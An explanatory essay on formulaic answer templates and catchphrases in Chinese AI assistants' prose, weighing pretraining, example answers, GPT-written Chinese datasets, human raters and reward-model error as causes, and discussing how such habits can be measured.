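# Formulaic answer templates in Chinese AI assistants and the role of reward training

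## What are the Chinese answer templates, and which steps of training could produce them?

Formulaic answer templates are fixed structures that AI assistants such as DeepSeek, Qwen and ChatGPT repeatedly use in Chinese answers, whether or not they suit the question. A typical answer opens with a general remark, goes through 首先 (first), 其次 (next) and 最后 (last) under bold headings, and ends with a paragraph that begins 总之 (in sum) and repeats the rest. Chinese readers call the effect AI味 (AI flavour) or AI腔 (AI tone), usually as a complaint. Developers train these assistants in several stages, and more than one stage could have introduced or strengthened the templates. Much of the controlled research on this is in English, so some of the conclusions about Chinese are inferences.

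### One question, two answers

Suppose somebody asks in Chinese how late in the afternoon they can drink coffee and still sleep at night. The two answers below are constructed examples. The first uses the full template:

> 合理安排咖啡的饮用时间，对于保持良好的睡眠来说是非常重要的。
>
> **一、了解咖啡因的作用**
>
> 首先，咖啡因是一种会对睡眠产生影响的物质，它在体内的停留时间通常为数小时。
>
> **二、确定合适的饮用时间**
>
> 其次，建议您在下午两点之前完成对咖啡的饮用，以便给身体提供足够的时间来进行代谢。
>
> **三、关注个体差异**
>
> 最后，每个人对咖啡因的敏感程度是不同的，您可以根据自身情况做出相应的调整。
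>
> 总之，通过了解咖啡因的作用、选择合适的饮用时间并关注个体差异，您可以在享受咖啡的同时，拥有一个更好的睡眠。

Here is a fairly literal translation. "Arranging the drinking time of coffee reasonably is very important for keeping good sleep. *1. Understand the effect of caffeine.* First, caffeine is a substance that produces an influence on sleep, and its staying time in the body is usually several hours. *2. Determine a suitable drinking time.* Next, it is advisable to complete the drinking of coffee before two in the afternoon, so as to provide the body with enough time to carry out metabolism. *3. Pay attention to individual differences.* Last, each person's sensitivity to caffeine is different, and you can make corresponding adjustments according to your own situation. In sum, by understanding the effect of caffeine, choosing a suitable drinking time and paying attention to individual differences, you can enjoy coffee and at the same time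 possess a better sleep."

A competent writer might put it like this:

> 下午两点以后就别喝了。咖啡因在体内减半要五六个小时，假如你十一点睡，两点喝的那杯到时候还剩三成左右。要是还睡不着，就提前到中午。

I'd avoid caffeine after two. Your body takes five or six hours to clear half of it, so if you go to bed at eleven, about a third of the caffeine from a two o'clock cup is still there. If you still can't sleep, you could move the cutoff to noon.

Both answers give the same advice, but the first takes about 200 characters and the second about 60. The first also doesn't mention the time of day until its second heading, and it leaves out how fast the body clears caffeine, the one fact that would let the reader adjust the advice.

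Four habits make up most of the difference. The *connective scaffold* is the sequence 首先, 其次, 最后 and 总之, which frames the first answer even though its three points are neither steps nor a ranking. *Stacked bold headings* divide the text into titled blocks, here with one sentence in each. The *closing summary* is the last paragraph, which only restates the headings. *Translationese* is wording that follows the patterns of another language, as translated text often does. For example, 完成对咖啡的饮用 ("complete the drinking of coffee") is grammatical, but in conversation people just say 喝 (drink).

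Real translationese can be odder than that. In *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不*, an article for the technology outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) complained about AI coding assistants producing phrases like 单腿哑火, roughly "single leg misfires". One internet user suggested that the phrase translates the English "one leg is dead", which programmers might say when one of two parallel paths has failed.

All of these devices have proper uses. A recipe needs ordered steps, headings help people search a long guide, and a summary helps at the end of twenty pages. Even some sentence patterns that came into Chinese through translation are now ordinary written Chinese. The devices become templates when an assistant keeps using them without need, for example by answering every question with a numbered list. This is hard to see in any single answer, where the list may be a reasonable choice.

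### Catchphrases are a different thing

The best-known complaint about AI Chinese concerns the sentence pattern 不是……而是…… (not X but Y). The popular-science outlet Guokr (果壳) mocked it in *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (August 2026), which the business site Huxiu also carried. In Guokr's example, an AI asked about boiling eggs replies that it is not just waiting for food to cook but precisely managing time and temperature. Guokr considers the pattern justified if somebody might hold the view that the sentence rejects. Telling people that a whale is not a fish but a mammal makes sense, because some people do think whales are fish. The egg reply fails this test because hardly anyone has a mistaken view of boiling eggs that needs correcting.

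The linguists Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) make this test precise in *Not X, but When*. For each use of "not X but Y", they check whether the context had made X a live possibility and whether rejecting X tells the reader anything new. Saying that the bottleneck is the disk and not the processor helps someone who has just upgraded the processor to no effect, but it is padding if nobody has mentioned the processor. Among 307 uses in the Chinese answers of five commercial models, only 1.3% were defective, while 52.8% were correct but unneeded. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers then had them audited. The templates can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether the coffee question raised a sequence that 首先 and 其次 could mark, and whether there was enough text for a heading to help anyone find anything.

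An editor can search for a catchphrase and delete it, but a template organises the whole answer and can remain after the catchphrases are gone. In November 2026 the writers' account 405游局 gave seven models the same short request for an article about a video game. Its report, *AI味，AI到底背不背锅？* (2026), found that the three newest, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, had mostly lost the stock wording. Their structure was still regular. Fable's text moved from phenomenon to evidence to analysis to conclusion, and the quoted passage from Gemini opened with 首先 ("first"). The test relied on one prompt and one reader's judgement, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does give a reason to count structure separately from phrases.

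### Xu Ben and the accusation of "AI腔"

People who write 首先 and 其次 themselves are now criticized for sounding like AI. In *是“AI腔”使世界荒诞，还是我们自己太荒唐？* ("Does 'AI tone' make the world absurd, or are we the absurd ones?"), Xu Ben (徐贲, 2026), an emeritus professor of English at Saint Mary's College of California, describes readers who find AI腔 in a tidy academic paper, a clearly argued article, or even an email that contains 首先, 其次 or 值得注意的是 (it is worth noting that). Xu notes that tutorials now teach people to remove the tone by cutting connectives, shortening sentences, shuffling the structure, or adding a few deliberate grammatical mistakes.

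Xu thinks this advice addresses the wrong problem, and illustrates why with a thought experiment, without having surveyed any readers. A three-sentence paragraph says that AI makes writing more efficient, lowers the cost of information and changes how people produce knowledge, and its sentences begin with 首先, 其次 and 最后. In Xu's account, readers call it AI writing at once, and some still do after Xu removes the markers and joins the sentences smoothly. The points keep their balanced, ascending arrangement, which Xu traces to a "default language" underneath the wording. If Xu is right, a count of connectives will miss some templated answers, and a model could drop every 首先 without changing how it arranges an answer.

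Xu's essay ends up sceptical of accusations that a text was written by AI. In one of its anecdotes, a reader suspected AI because a text contained a mistake too crude for a human. In another, an editor took a clumsy manuscript for human work because AI would never write so badly. By such reasoning, any feature of a text can be used as evidence that AI wrote it. *看什么都像AI，而且好像来不及了* (2026), from the magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), describes how a commenter found a strong AI flavour in an article about AI by one of the magazine's journalists. The journalist then realised that writers cannot prove that a human typed the words.

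Xu concludes that the distinction is meaningless and that people should ask whether a text is true and clear. This seems right to me for single texts by unknown authors, but it applies less to studies of known models. A researcher who generates a thousand answers from one model already knows where they came from, and can count how often the arrangement recurs and check whether the questions called for it.

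### How an assistant gets its training

An assistant's training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict each fragment from the ones before it. The result is a *base model*, which continues text rather than really answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

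In the next step, *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects *demonstration data*, which are questions paired with example answers, and trains the model to imitate the answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as the phase in which a model learns to recognise and respond to instructions. Lambert adds that it teaches formatting. The training does not separate an example's substance from its writer's manner, so the model learns the layout together with the facts. If a large share of the Chinese examples end with 总之, a model that imitates them well will end many of its own answers the same way.

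Then the developer gathers *preference data*. A person, or a model acting as an *AI judge*, compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one, usually without giving a reason. One rater might pick the long coffee answer because it looks thorough and another because its advice seems sound, but their choices would look the same in the data.

A separate model, the *reward model*, learns from thousands of such comparisons to score answers, usually giving the preferred ones higher scores. It can then score far more answers than people could read. In the *optimization* step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization) adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The assistant has no example answers to imitate in this step and learns from its own attempts, so a habit has to appear at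 least occasionally before a reward can strengthen it. Once it does, even a small advantage in score may make it much more common.

Some developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO generates no new answers during this training. Lambert regards preference training, with or without a reward model, as largely a matter of style. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards results that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem, and does not directly reward headings.

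*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can be used at several of these training steps. In the simplest case, the teacher generates the demonstration data that people would otherwise have written, and the student learns the teacher's style along with its knowledge.

### The candidate causes

Guokr's article gives the two popular explanations for the catchphrase, that people wrote that way first and that human feedback then rewarded it, but offers no experiment for either. Both can be extended to the templates. Together with the other steps of training, they give five candidate explanations, which lead to different predictions.

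Pretraining text is the earliest possible source of the template. Chinese school compositions and official speeches are full of 首先 and 其次, and web pages are full of headings. If this is the source, a base model that has seen a few sample questions and answers should already produce the template, at about the rate of the human writing it learned from, and later training should change little. One small English result makes the idea worth testing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base version produced 28 features of markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bold and lists, in 8,186 words. The instruction-trained version produced 5 in 9,241 words. So formatting can appear before the later stages of training, and those stages can also suppress it. Ten essay topics and one small model are too little evidence to tell which happens more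 often, and the result is not direct evidence about Chinese.

If *demonstration data* are responsible, the habits should become much more common at supervised fine-tuning, before any reward training, and should be more frequent when the examples contain them more often. Rewriting the examples in plain paragraphs should remove most of the template. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on English prompts. Many of the differences between the two in headers and in stock openings and closings became pronounced at fine-tuning. Later stages widened some of these differences and narrowed others. This is consistent with habits starting in the examples and changing under reward training, but it does not show which examples were responsible.

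A third possibility is that Chinese assistants were trained on answers from models that learned mainly from English. This is a special case of learning from demonstrations, but it needs separate evidence. An assistant trained this way should resemble the model it copied more than it resembles other assistants, and its Chinese should show English sentence patterns as well as the English layout. Assistants trained on good Chinese human writing should show less of both. Qiu and colleagues measured how alike 18 models are, on a scale where 0 means as unlike as random pairs of answers and 1 means as alike as two answers from the same model. Use of lists scored 0.70, while stock openings scored 0.115 and stock closings 0.101. Two unrelated models may therefore both use lists heavily, so a shared distinctive closing is better evidence of copying, at least in English.

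Human raters may like the template. Guokr compares them to a language teacher who gives higher marks to parallel phrasing and an air of analysis. If *human raters* are the cause, Chinese readers who compare two answers with the same content should choose the templated one more often than chance. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would only learn the raters' taste more exactly. *Large Language Models* notes that the raters in early work on human feedback were unrepresentative and the data almost entirely English, so a taste formed on English answers could also have carried over to Chinese ones.

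Chinese readers often complain about the template, but raters may still favor it because they compare only two answers to one question at a time. The template may look tidy at first and become irritating only after a reader has seen it many times, which these comparisons don't measure.

The last possible source is error in the reward model. A *reward-model artifact* is a feature that the reward model scores higher than the people whose preferences it is meant to predict would. To distinguish an artifact from human taste, a researcher needs to compare people's choices with the reward model's scores on the same pairs of answers. Suppose that people choose the templated version of an otherwise identical answer 52% of the time, but the reward model scores it higher 80% of the time. Most of the reward model's preference for the template would then be error. If people also chose the template 80%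 of the time, the reward model would be matching their preferences. If the template is an artifact, it should also keep spreading as optimization continues, while readers' ratings level off or fall.

These causes can combine, and the four habits may well have different origins. Chinese school essays could be the source of 首先 and the closing summary, but handwritten compositions contain no markdown. Phrases like 完成对咖啡的饮用 are unlikely to come from native Chinese writing. A rater or a reward model could give any of the four habits higher scores once it appears, so a rise during reward training does not by itself show where a habit began.

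## How common are the templates, and how can they be counted?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current assistants use 首先…其次…最后…总之, needless headings or closing summaries in their Chinese answers. Researchers described the pattern within two months of ChatGPT's release and have since measured some related habits, especially the "not X but Y" catchphrase. Those figures show roughly how common such habits are, though they show much more clearly how a count can go wrong.

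### The record from 2023

*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), which pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Its Chinese part has 12,853 questions, 22,259 human answers and 17,522 ChatGPT answers. The English part has about twice as many questions. The human answers in Chinese came from existing collections on medicine, law, finance, psychology and general knowledge, and from entries in the online encyclopaedia Baidu Baike. ChatGPT was only available through its website at the time, so the researchers entered the questions there, opening a new conversation for each one to keep earlier answers from affecting later ones.

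Volunteers then browsed at least 100 sets of answers each and wrote down what they noticed. According to the researchers' summary of more than 200 comments, ChatGPT tends to define the main concept, work through the answer step by step and finish with a summary, and it favours connectives such as "Firstly", "Secondly" and "Finally". This is close to the template. But the volunteers didn't count how often these features appeared, and the summary combines comments on both languages, so it doesn't show what share of the Chinese answers looked like this.

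Frequent ChatGPT users identified its Chinese answers 86% of the time when shown one answer at a time, and 93% of the time when a human answer was shown alongside. People who had never heard of ChatGPT did so 54% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 17 volunteers, but they fit the idea that the style becomes noticeable through repetition. The frequent users could also have been relying on tone or vocabulary.

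Detectors can identify ChatGPT's answers very accurately without being a good measure of templates. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's Chinese answers from human ones, then trained another after deleting every sentence that contained a telltale phrase. The F1 score, which combines how many ChatGPT answers a detector finds with how often it is right, fell only from 98.79 to 98.14. High accuracy did not require the structure of a full answer either, because a classifier that worked on single sentences, which have no headings or closing summary, still scored 95.75.

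The researchers also attributed ChatGPT's long, detailed answers directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they had no earlier version of the model to compare it with. They warned that their conclusions about Chinese might be imprecise because ChatGPT had probably learned mostly from English.

In *A Comparative Study of Language between Artificial Intelligence and Human*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed 159 linguistic features of human and ChatGPT answers to open-domain Chinese questions and sorted them into five groups. The answers differed mainly in three groups: basic descriptive features, how common the words were, and how varied they were. Cohesion, the group that probably includes connectives, was not one of the three. So connectives such as 首先 and 其次 may not have been what most distinguished ChatGPT's Chinese in 2023, although ChatGPT could still have used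 them more than people did.

### What researchers have counted since

Results for Korean suggest that whether connectives stand out can depend on which texts are compared. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) ranks the features that best separate human from model-written Korean in two collections, KatFish and KOLING. In KatFish, comma use and other syntactic features dominate the ranking. In KOLING, which controls for more of the biases that make detection easy, the overuse of formal discourse markers is among the ten strongest differences. Something similar may be true of Chinese, but the Korean results don't provide a rate for Chinese.

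The closest Chinese measurement comes from Peng and colleagues, who studied the pattern 不是……而是……. They gave five commercial models 1,061 Chinese prompts from four benchmarks and got 5,285 usable answers. The table shows the share of answers that contained the pattern at least once and the pattern's density in the same answers.

| Model | Answers with the pattern | Uses per 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
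| Qwen3.8 Flash | 34.2% | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.6% | 2.54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.5% | 2.97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.0% | 1.20 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 11.8% | 1.10 |

Given the same prompts, Qwen used the pattern in almost three times as many answers as GLM, so a single rate for "AI Chinese" would be misleading. Small open models differ even more. Ten of the twelve that the researchers tested, all with about seven or eight billion parameters, used the pattern less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, below the human rate of 0.94. A small open model is cheap to run, but it is worth checking that it uses the pattern before studying templates in it.

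These figures don't show how often models use the connective scaffold, since a model may avoid one habit and overuse the other. They do suggest that at least some of the summing-up in Chinese answers repeats earlier material, though nobody counted the summaries themselves. When the models used "not X but Y" merely to repeat a correction they had already made, the repetition typically came 86% of the way through the answer. Words signalling a summary preceded about a third of these repetitions, but only 8% of the useful uses.

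### Present, or present without need?

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence up to 1 October 2026 on repetitive language in models from eight developers, in English and Chinese. It defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation requires. It sorts tics into seven categories, each with a question about context, and the templates fall under several of them. Closing summaries belong to "stock framing", where the question is whether the frame helps the reader or appears regardless of the task. Headings and restatements belong to "excessive elaboration", where the question is how much relevant information readers get for their effort. The scaffold fits best under "rhetorical template", together with formulaic contrasts and fixed paragraph rhythms.

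The review proposes two measures. *Response incidence* is the share of all answers that contain a pattern. *Contextually unwarranted incidence* is the share of all answers in which at least one use of the pattern is unnecessary or inappropriate. If N is the number of answers, C the number containing the pattern and W the number containing it without need, then

- response incidence = C / N
- unwarranted incidence = W / N

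Suppose a researcher collects 200 Chinese answers from one model, and 120 of them contain the scaffold. Annotators read those 120 alongside the questions and decide that 75 needed the scaffold, for instance because the answer gave instructions that have to be followed in order, and that the other 45 did not. Response incidence is 120/200, or 60%, and unwarranted incidence is 45/200, or 22.5%.

Now suppose a second model uses the scaffold in only 50 of 200 answers, but again 45 of those answers did not need it. Its response incidence is 25%, less than half the first model's, while its unwarranted incidence is the same. Judged by a simple search for 首先, the second model would look like a much better writer, even though nearly all of its scaffolds are padding and most of the first model's are useful.

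Response incidence also depends on the prompts. A test set full of recipes and installation guides will produce a high figure even from a model that uses templates only where they are warranted. Unwarranted incidence depends less on the prompts, but somebody has to judge every case, and people disagree. Peng and colleagues had two annotators with a background in linguistics independently label 100 uses of "not X but Y" as substantive, optional or defective, and the two agreed on 77. The paper describes the agreement as moderate after correcting for chance, but the corrected figure it prints is 0.077, which is close to no agreement beyond chance, so either the description or the figure must be wrong. Even at 77% agreement, annotators would disagree about some 28 of the 120 scaffolds in the example, which could easily move the result by several percentage points. With only 200 answers, sampling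 error adds about six points either way.

In the same study, 11 of 33 human uses of "not X but Y" (a third) were correct but unneeded, compared with 52.8% of the models' uses. The size of the gap is uncertain because an AI system labelled the human examples and nobody reviewed its labels, but zero is clearly the wrong benchmark for the models. Both figures are shares of uses, so multiplying 52.8% by the 34.2% of Qwen's answers that contain the pattern would not give the share of Qwen's answers with an unneeded use. An answer can contain several uses, and the annotated sample was not representative of all answers.

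### Finding the markers in Chinese text

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a plain search can find a marker where there isn't one. For example, 老总之前说过 ("the boss said so before") contains the characters 总之 ("in sum"), but they belong to two different words, 老总 ("boss") and 之前 ("before"). A word-segmentation program will usually separate them correctly, but the count then depends on the program, so Wu and colleagues want researchers to state their segmentation rules.

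Segmentation doesn't exclude cases where 最后 or 其次 is a separate word but isn't used as it is in the template. 最后一班地铁 means "the last metro", and 价格其次 means that price is secondary. In 最后，撒上葱花 ("last, sprinkle on the spring onions"), 最后 opens the sentence as it does in the template, but it marks the actual last step of a recipe.

A stricter rule could require 首先 and then 其次 or 最后, each at the start of a sentence. This would remove most false matches but miss answers that use 第一 and 第二 ("first", "second") or close with 综上所述 ("to sum up the above"). The detector for "not X but Y" has the same trade-off, because it requires a comma before 而是 and misses the version without one. To correct the total for the scaffold, a researcher could hand-check a sample of the matches and a sample of the answers without matches. The corrected total would still miss arrangements like the one in Xu Ben's thought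 experiment.

Headings are easier to count in a model's raw output, where symbols mark them. Text copied from an app may lose those symbols, and a line that begins with 一、 ("one") can serve as a heading without any. Closing summaries are the hardest to find automatically, because some have no marker, and a last paragraph that begins with 总之 ("in short") may contain the answer's only clear recommendation. The practical test of whether a last paragraph only summarizes is to delete it and see whether the reader loses anything.

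### Length and the human baseline

Longer answers are more likely to show any given habit at least once. If every paragraph has a 5% chance of containing a needless connective, a four-paragraph answer has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and a twelve-paragraph answer has a 46% chance. A model that writes twelve paragraphs would therefore look much worse on response incidence (the share of answers with at least one instance) than a model that writes four, even if both write each paragraph in the same way.

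Dividing by length solves this for connectives but distorts the count of closing summaries, which normally occur once per answer. A model that ends every answer with a summary produces 25 summaries per 10,000 characters if its answers are 400 characters long, but only about 6 if they are 1,600 characters long. Scaffolds and closing summaries are therefore better counted per answer, and headings per thousand characters, with answer length reported in both cases.

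The overall average lengths in HC3 are misleading because they hide large differences between subjects. Its Chinese human answers average 102 words and ChatGPT's 115, but in law people averaged 29 words and ChatGPT 144. A 29-word answer has little room for 首先, 其次, 最后 and 总之. In psychology, people wrote more than ChatGPT, 255 words against 165, so if ChatGPT used the template more often even there, length could not be the reason. The corpus is public, so this would be easy to count, though the result would describe a model from the winter of 2022–23.

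The choice of human writing for comparison matters at least as much. Peng and colleagues collected 572,412 Chinese characters of human writing from sources including medical advice, exam answers, student essays and HC3. People used "not X but Y" 1.30 times per 10,000 characters when answering general questions, 0.20 times in professional tasks, and not at all in the maths, logic and role-play material. The human rate averages 0.94 across the four kinds of task used to compare people with models, and 0.66 across the whole collection. The models' rates were 2.5 to 9.2 times the 0.94 average. The people and the models answered different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

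The choice of baseline could decide the result for the scaffold, since an assistant might look restrained next to school compositions and far too formal next to forum replies. The fairest baseline would be competent writers' answers to the same questions, written for the same reader and at about the same length. Nobody appears to have collected such answers to compare with current models.

### Reasoning text and moving targets

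Many assistants now write out some reasoning before they answer, and some apps display it. A model may plan with 首先 and 最后 and then give a plain two-sentence reply. If a researcher saves both as one text, the reply will count as templated. Wu and colleagues cite a February 2025 discussion on the Chinese developers' forum V2EX, in which users recorded stock openings in DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning and kept them separate from the final answers. The review argues that any study should do the same. Length figures should also separate the two, because reported token totals can include the reasoning.

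The model may also change during a study. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it under the same service name with a version that repeated its tool calls less. Answers collected on the 24th and the 26th would therefore come from different models. The problem is worse with an app that doesn't disclose its model, because a researcher can record only the app's name and the date.

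### What Chinese users reported in 2026

The review also lists public posts about current models, including about a dozen by Chinese users in 2026. In July, V2EX users said that ChatGPT's answers were long and document-like, and that its recommendations changed from one turn to the next. A Weibo user complained in August about repeated descriptions and stacked modifiers in DeepSeek's prose. In September, V2EX users criticised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for coined expressions, unusual syntax and convoluted sentences, but praised some of its technical work. A writer on Xiaohongshu, a social network, objected to ChatGPT's constant contrasts and overuse of connectives meaning "even" and "however".

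Other posts were favourable. After a day's use, one Xiaohongshu user found the prose of Claude Opus 5.5 less recognisably artificial. A reviewer on the question-and-answer site Zhihu liked the layout of a presentation by ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, but had asked the model for short sentences and selected points. An article on WeChat praised the fiction that GPT-6 Astra wrote with a writing add-on, but found repeated explanations in a popular-science text of about 2,000 characters that the model wrote without one. The two texts differed in both task and instructions, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

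None of the Chinese posts, as the review summarises them, mentions the sequence 首先…其次…最后…总之. The closest complaints are about document-like answers and repeated explanations. The catalogue doesn't show whether users have stopped remarking on the sequence, newer models use it less, or the searches missed posts that mention it. Wu and colleagues searched for terms such as stock phrases, repetition and excessive length, so they were more likely to find users who comment on these patterns. Nobody knows how many answers these users read without complaint. Several posts don't identify the model, and people replying in the same thread influence each other. The review therefore uses the posts to suggest what to test, and doesn't estimate how common any pattern is.

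The review reports few comparable measurements for the newest models. The catchphrase study, which appeared later that month, filled a small part of the gap, but four of its five models carry the "Flash" label that developers give to faster, cheaper versions. The flagship models released since then, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, came too late for the review and were not in the catchphrase study. There is little evidence of how they structure Chinese answers beyond 405游局's one-prompt test.

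## Did the templates come from example answers, including those written by English-trained models?

At least one Chinese developer deliberately wrote a template into its training examples. *Yi* (2024), a technical report by 01.AI, describes fine-tuning the company's bilingual chat models on fewer than 10,000 dialogues, which its engineers wrote and polished over several rounds. The answers generally have an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and the body is usually a list of bullet points. 01.AI calls this its default style and says it extended the style from LIMA, an English dataset.

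A model can therefore learn the template by imitation, before any reward is involved. It is harder to tell how much of the Yi models' Chinese this explains, because 01.AI doesn't say what share of the examples used the default style, separate the Chinese examples from the English ones, or report how often the finished models write this way. 01.AI also built software for preference training, which may have influenced the released models too. And because the engineers revised their examples in response to user feedback, if users liked tidy conclusions, that preference could have reached the models through the examples.

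### What LIMA contributed

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few examples it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 questions and answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. The resulting model is also called LIMA. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of leading assistants. In 43% of cases, they preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's or saw no significant difference.

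The researchers explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, choosing the examples largely means choosing a format. The researchers wanted varied questions but answers in a similar style. They took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, discarded any under 1,200 characters or in the first person, and removed links and images but kept lists. The coffee answer described earlier would have been too short. They also wrote 200 answers themselves, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it.

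Another 200 examples, a fifth of the total, came from the how-to site wikiHow. The articles are so long that they make up just over half of all the answer text. They also have a rigid layout. One, on how to be a lazy college student, opens with a paragraph of general remarks, followed by the heading "Part 1 of 3: prioritize what's important" and bullet points that each begin with an instruction.

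A human-written answer to someone nervous about presenting at their first academic conference comes even closer to the template. It begins by remarking that a first conference may seem bewildering, gives five tips as bullet points, and closes with a paragraph that starts with "Ultimately". That paragraph offers reassurance and doesn't repeat the tips, so it isn't quite a summary, but it appears where the template would have one.

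LIMA used the same arrangement for a new question. A parent asked how a bright six-year-old who found her classmates boring could make friends. LIMA complimented the daughter, introduced "a few ideas", listed five under short imperative titles, and ended with a paragraph about the most important thing. Reward training can't have caused this, because LIMA had none. This is only one English example, though, and LIMA answered some other questions in plain paragraphs. The pretraining data probably also included many advice columns with this structure, in which case fine-tuning only had to make an already learned structure more likely.

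A handful of examples can affect how a model structures its answers. An early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the parts of the answer, so the researchers added six examples with such requirements, including a product page with fixed sections. LIMA could then write a marketing plan under five requested headings, although none of its examples was a marketing plan. However, the researchers tried only a few prompts, and those prompts specified the structure, whereas a template appears without the user requesting it.

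Later work supports the hypothesis for format but not for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models made fewer style and formatting errors after only 100 examples. Further examples did little to reduce those errors, but the models' reasoning kept improving. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the shallow part of what a model learns after pretraining and adds only that to the base model. The base model had tended to answer directly, and sometimes wrongly, but with the addition it organised its points in a numbered sequence. Some changes are as small as starting a sentence with "Therefore" instead of "The", which leads the model to sum up. If this also happens in Chinese, a slightly higher chance of starting a paragraph with 总 could produce a whole closing summary.

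LIMA also illustrates how a bias toward formatting can enter the choice of examples. To compare datasets, the researchers had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of answers from 1 to 6, and told it to give a 6 only to answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Formatting wasn't the only factor, since a model trained on wikiHow's formatted articles scored lower than one trained on Stack Exchange. But a developer who picked examples by this grade would tend to pick formatted ones.

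### The school essay

Chinese composition lessons teach a very similar plan under the name 总分总 (general, specific, general). The first paragraph states the main point, each middle paragraph develops one aspect of it, and the last returns to the main point. 首先, 其次 and 最后 are standard openings for the middle paragraphs, and 总之 for the last. Teachers also recommend 首尾呼应, an ending that echoes the beginning. Repeating the point makes sense in an exam, where the marker has many scripts to read and the student has to show control of the argument.

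There is no direct evidence that this tradition reached the assistants through their training examples. 01.AI credits its format to LIMA and doesn't mention composition teaching. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *COIG-CQIA*, did include 2,000 items from middle and high school exams in a Chinese training dataset. But they describe these as questions with detailed answers, and nobody has traced the template to them.

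The structure alone can't show where the templates came from, because schools in English-speaking countries also teach an introduction, a body and a conclusion. A Chinese assistant could have learned it from either tradition or both. Chinese school essays may also have had an indirect influence, because engineers who learned 总分总 as children might find LIMA's format natural and see no reason to change it. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

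### Chinese examples written by GPT models

When researchers and companies in China began building their own assistants in 2023, good Chinese examples were scarce and OpenAI's models could write them cheaply. *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* (Ji, Gong et al., 2023) describes several ways of doing this. Two of these started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model from 175 sample tasks.

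The simplest way to get Chinese examples was to translate all of Alpaca, including the answers. Another team had ChatGPT translate only the instructions and then asked GPT-4 to answer them in Chinese. Ji and colleagues at the company Beike also had ChatGPT write new Chinese examples for their project BELLE, including conversations in which it played both the user and the assistant. ChatGPT kept producing the same few situations, such as asking about the weather or booking plane tickets, so the researchers supplied the first exchange and had it continue. They filtered 2.3 million of these examples down to 500,000.

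Other projects then reused the results. According to *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023), the Firefly dataset combines 23 existing Chinese datasets with half a million BELLE examples. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a set for the Chinese model MOSS that combines 100,000 items of user data from the beta test of an earlier version with text from GPT-3.5-Turbo. *An Empirical Study* also lists HC3, the corpus of human and ChatGPT answers from early 2023, among the sets for training Chinese models, so the answers in which volunteers had noticed definitions, steps and summaries were available for other models to imitate.

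Early test scores gave developers a reason to use more of this material. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaMA on different mixtures of examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers to 1,000 Chinese instructions on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on GPT-4's Chinese answers produced a score of 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the older model's translated answers. Adding the BELLE examples to another mixture raised its score from 0.670 to 0.762, though the researchers warn that some of that gain may have come from the similarity between BELLE and the test. ChatGPT was also grading imitations of its own writing or GPT-4's. The researchers' best model wrote longer answers than ChatGPT, and they suspected that the GPT-4 answers or the multi-turn conversations were the cause, but they didn't test this. They also didn't count templates.

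Liang and colleagues complained that existing Chinese datasets mostly came from English-centric models and didn't fit the way Chinese people use an assistant. Their alternative dataset has 45,173 examples from 18 sources, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu, encyclopaedias, exams and older Chinese datasets. They used GPT-4 to help filter the examples, so the dataset isn't completely independent of GPT models.

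Reviewers checked 100 of these examples and found over 95% acceptable on each of four criteria. Most of the answers they rejected as not complete or detailed enough lacked the redundant information GPT-4 would include. Liang and colleagues considered the brevity natural, since most of the answers came from people writing online. The reviewers may already have been judging human answers by what they expected from an AI.

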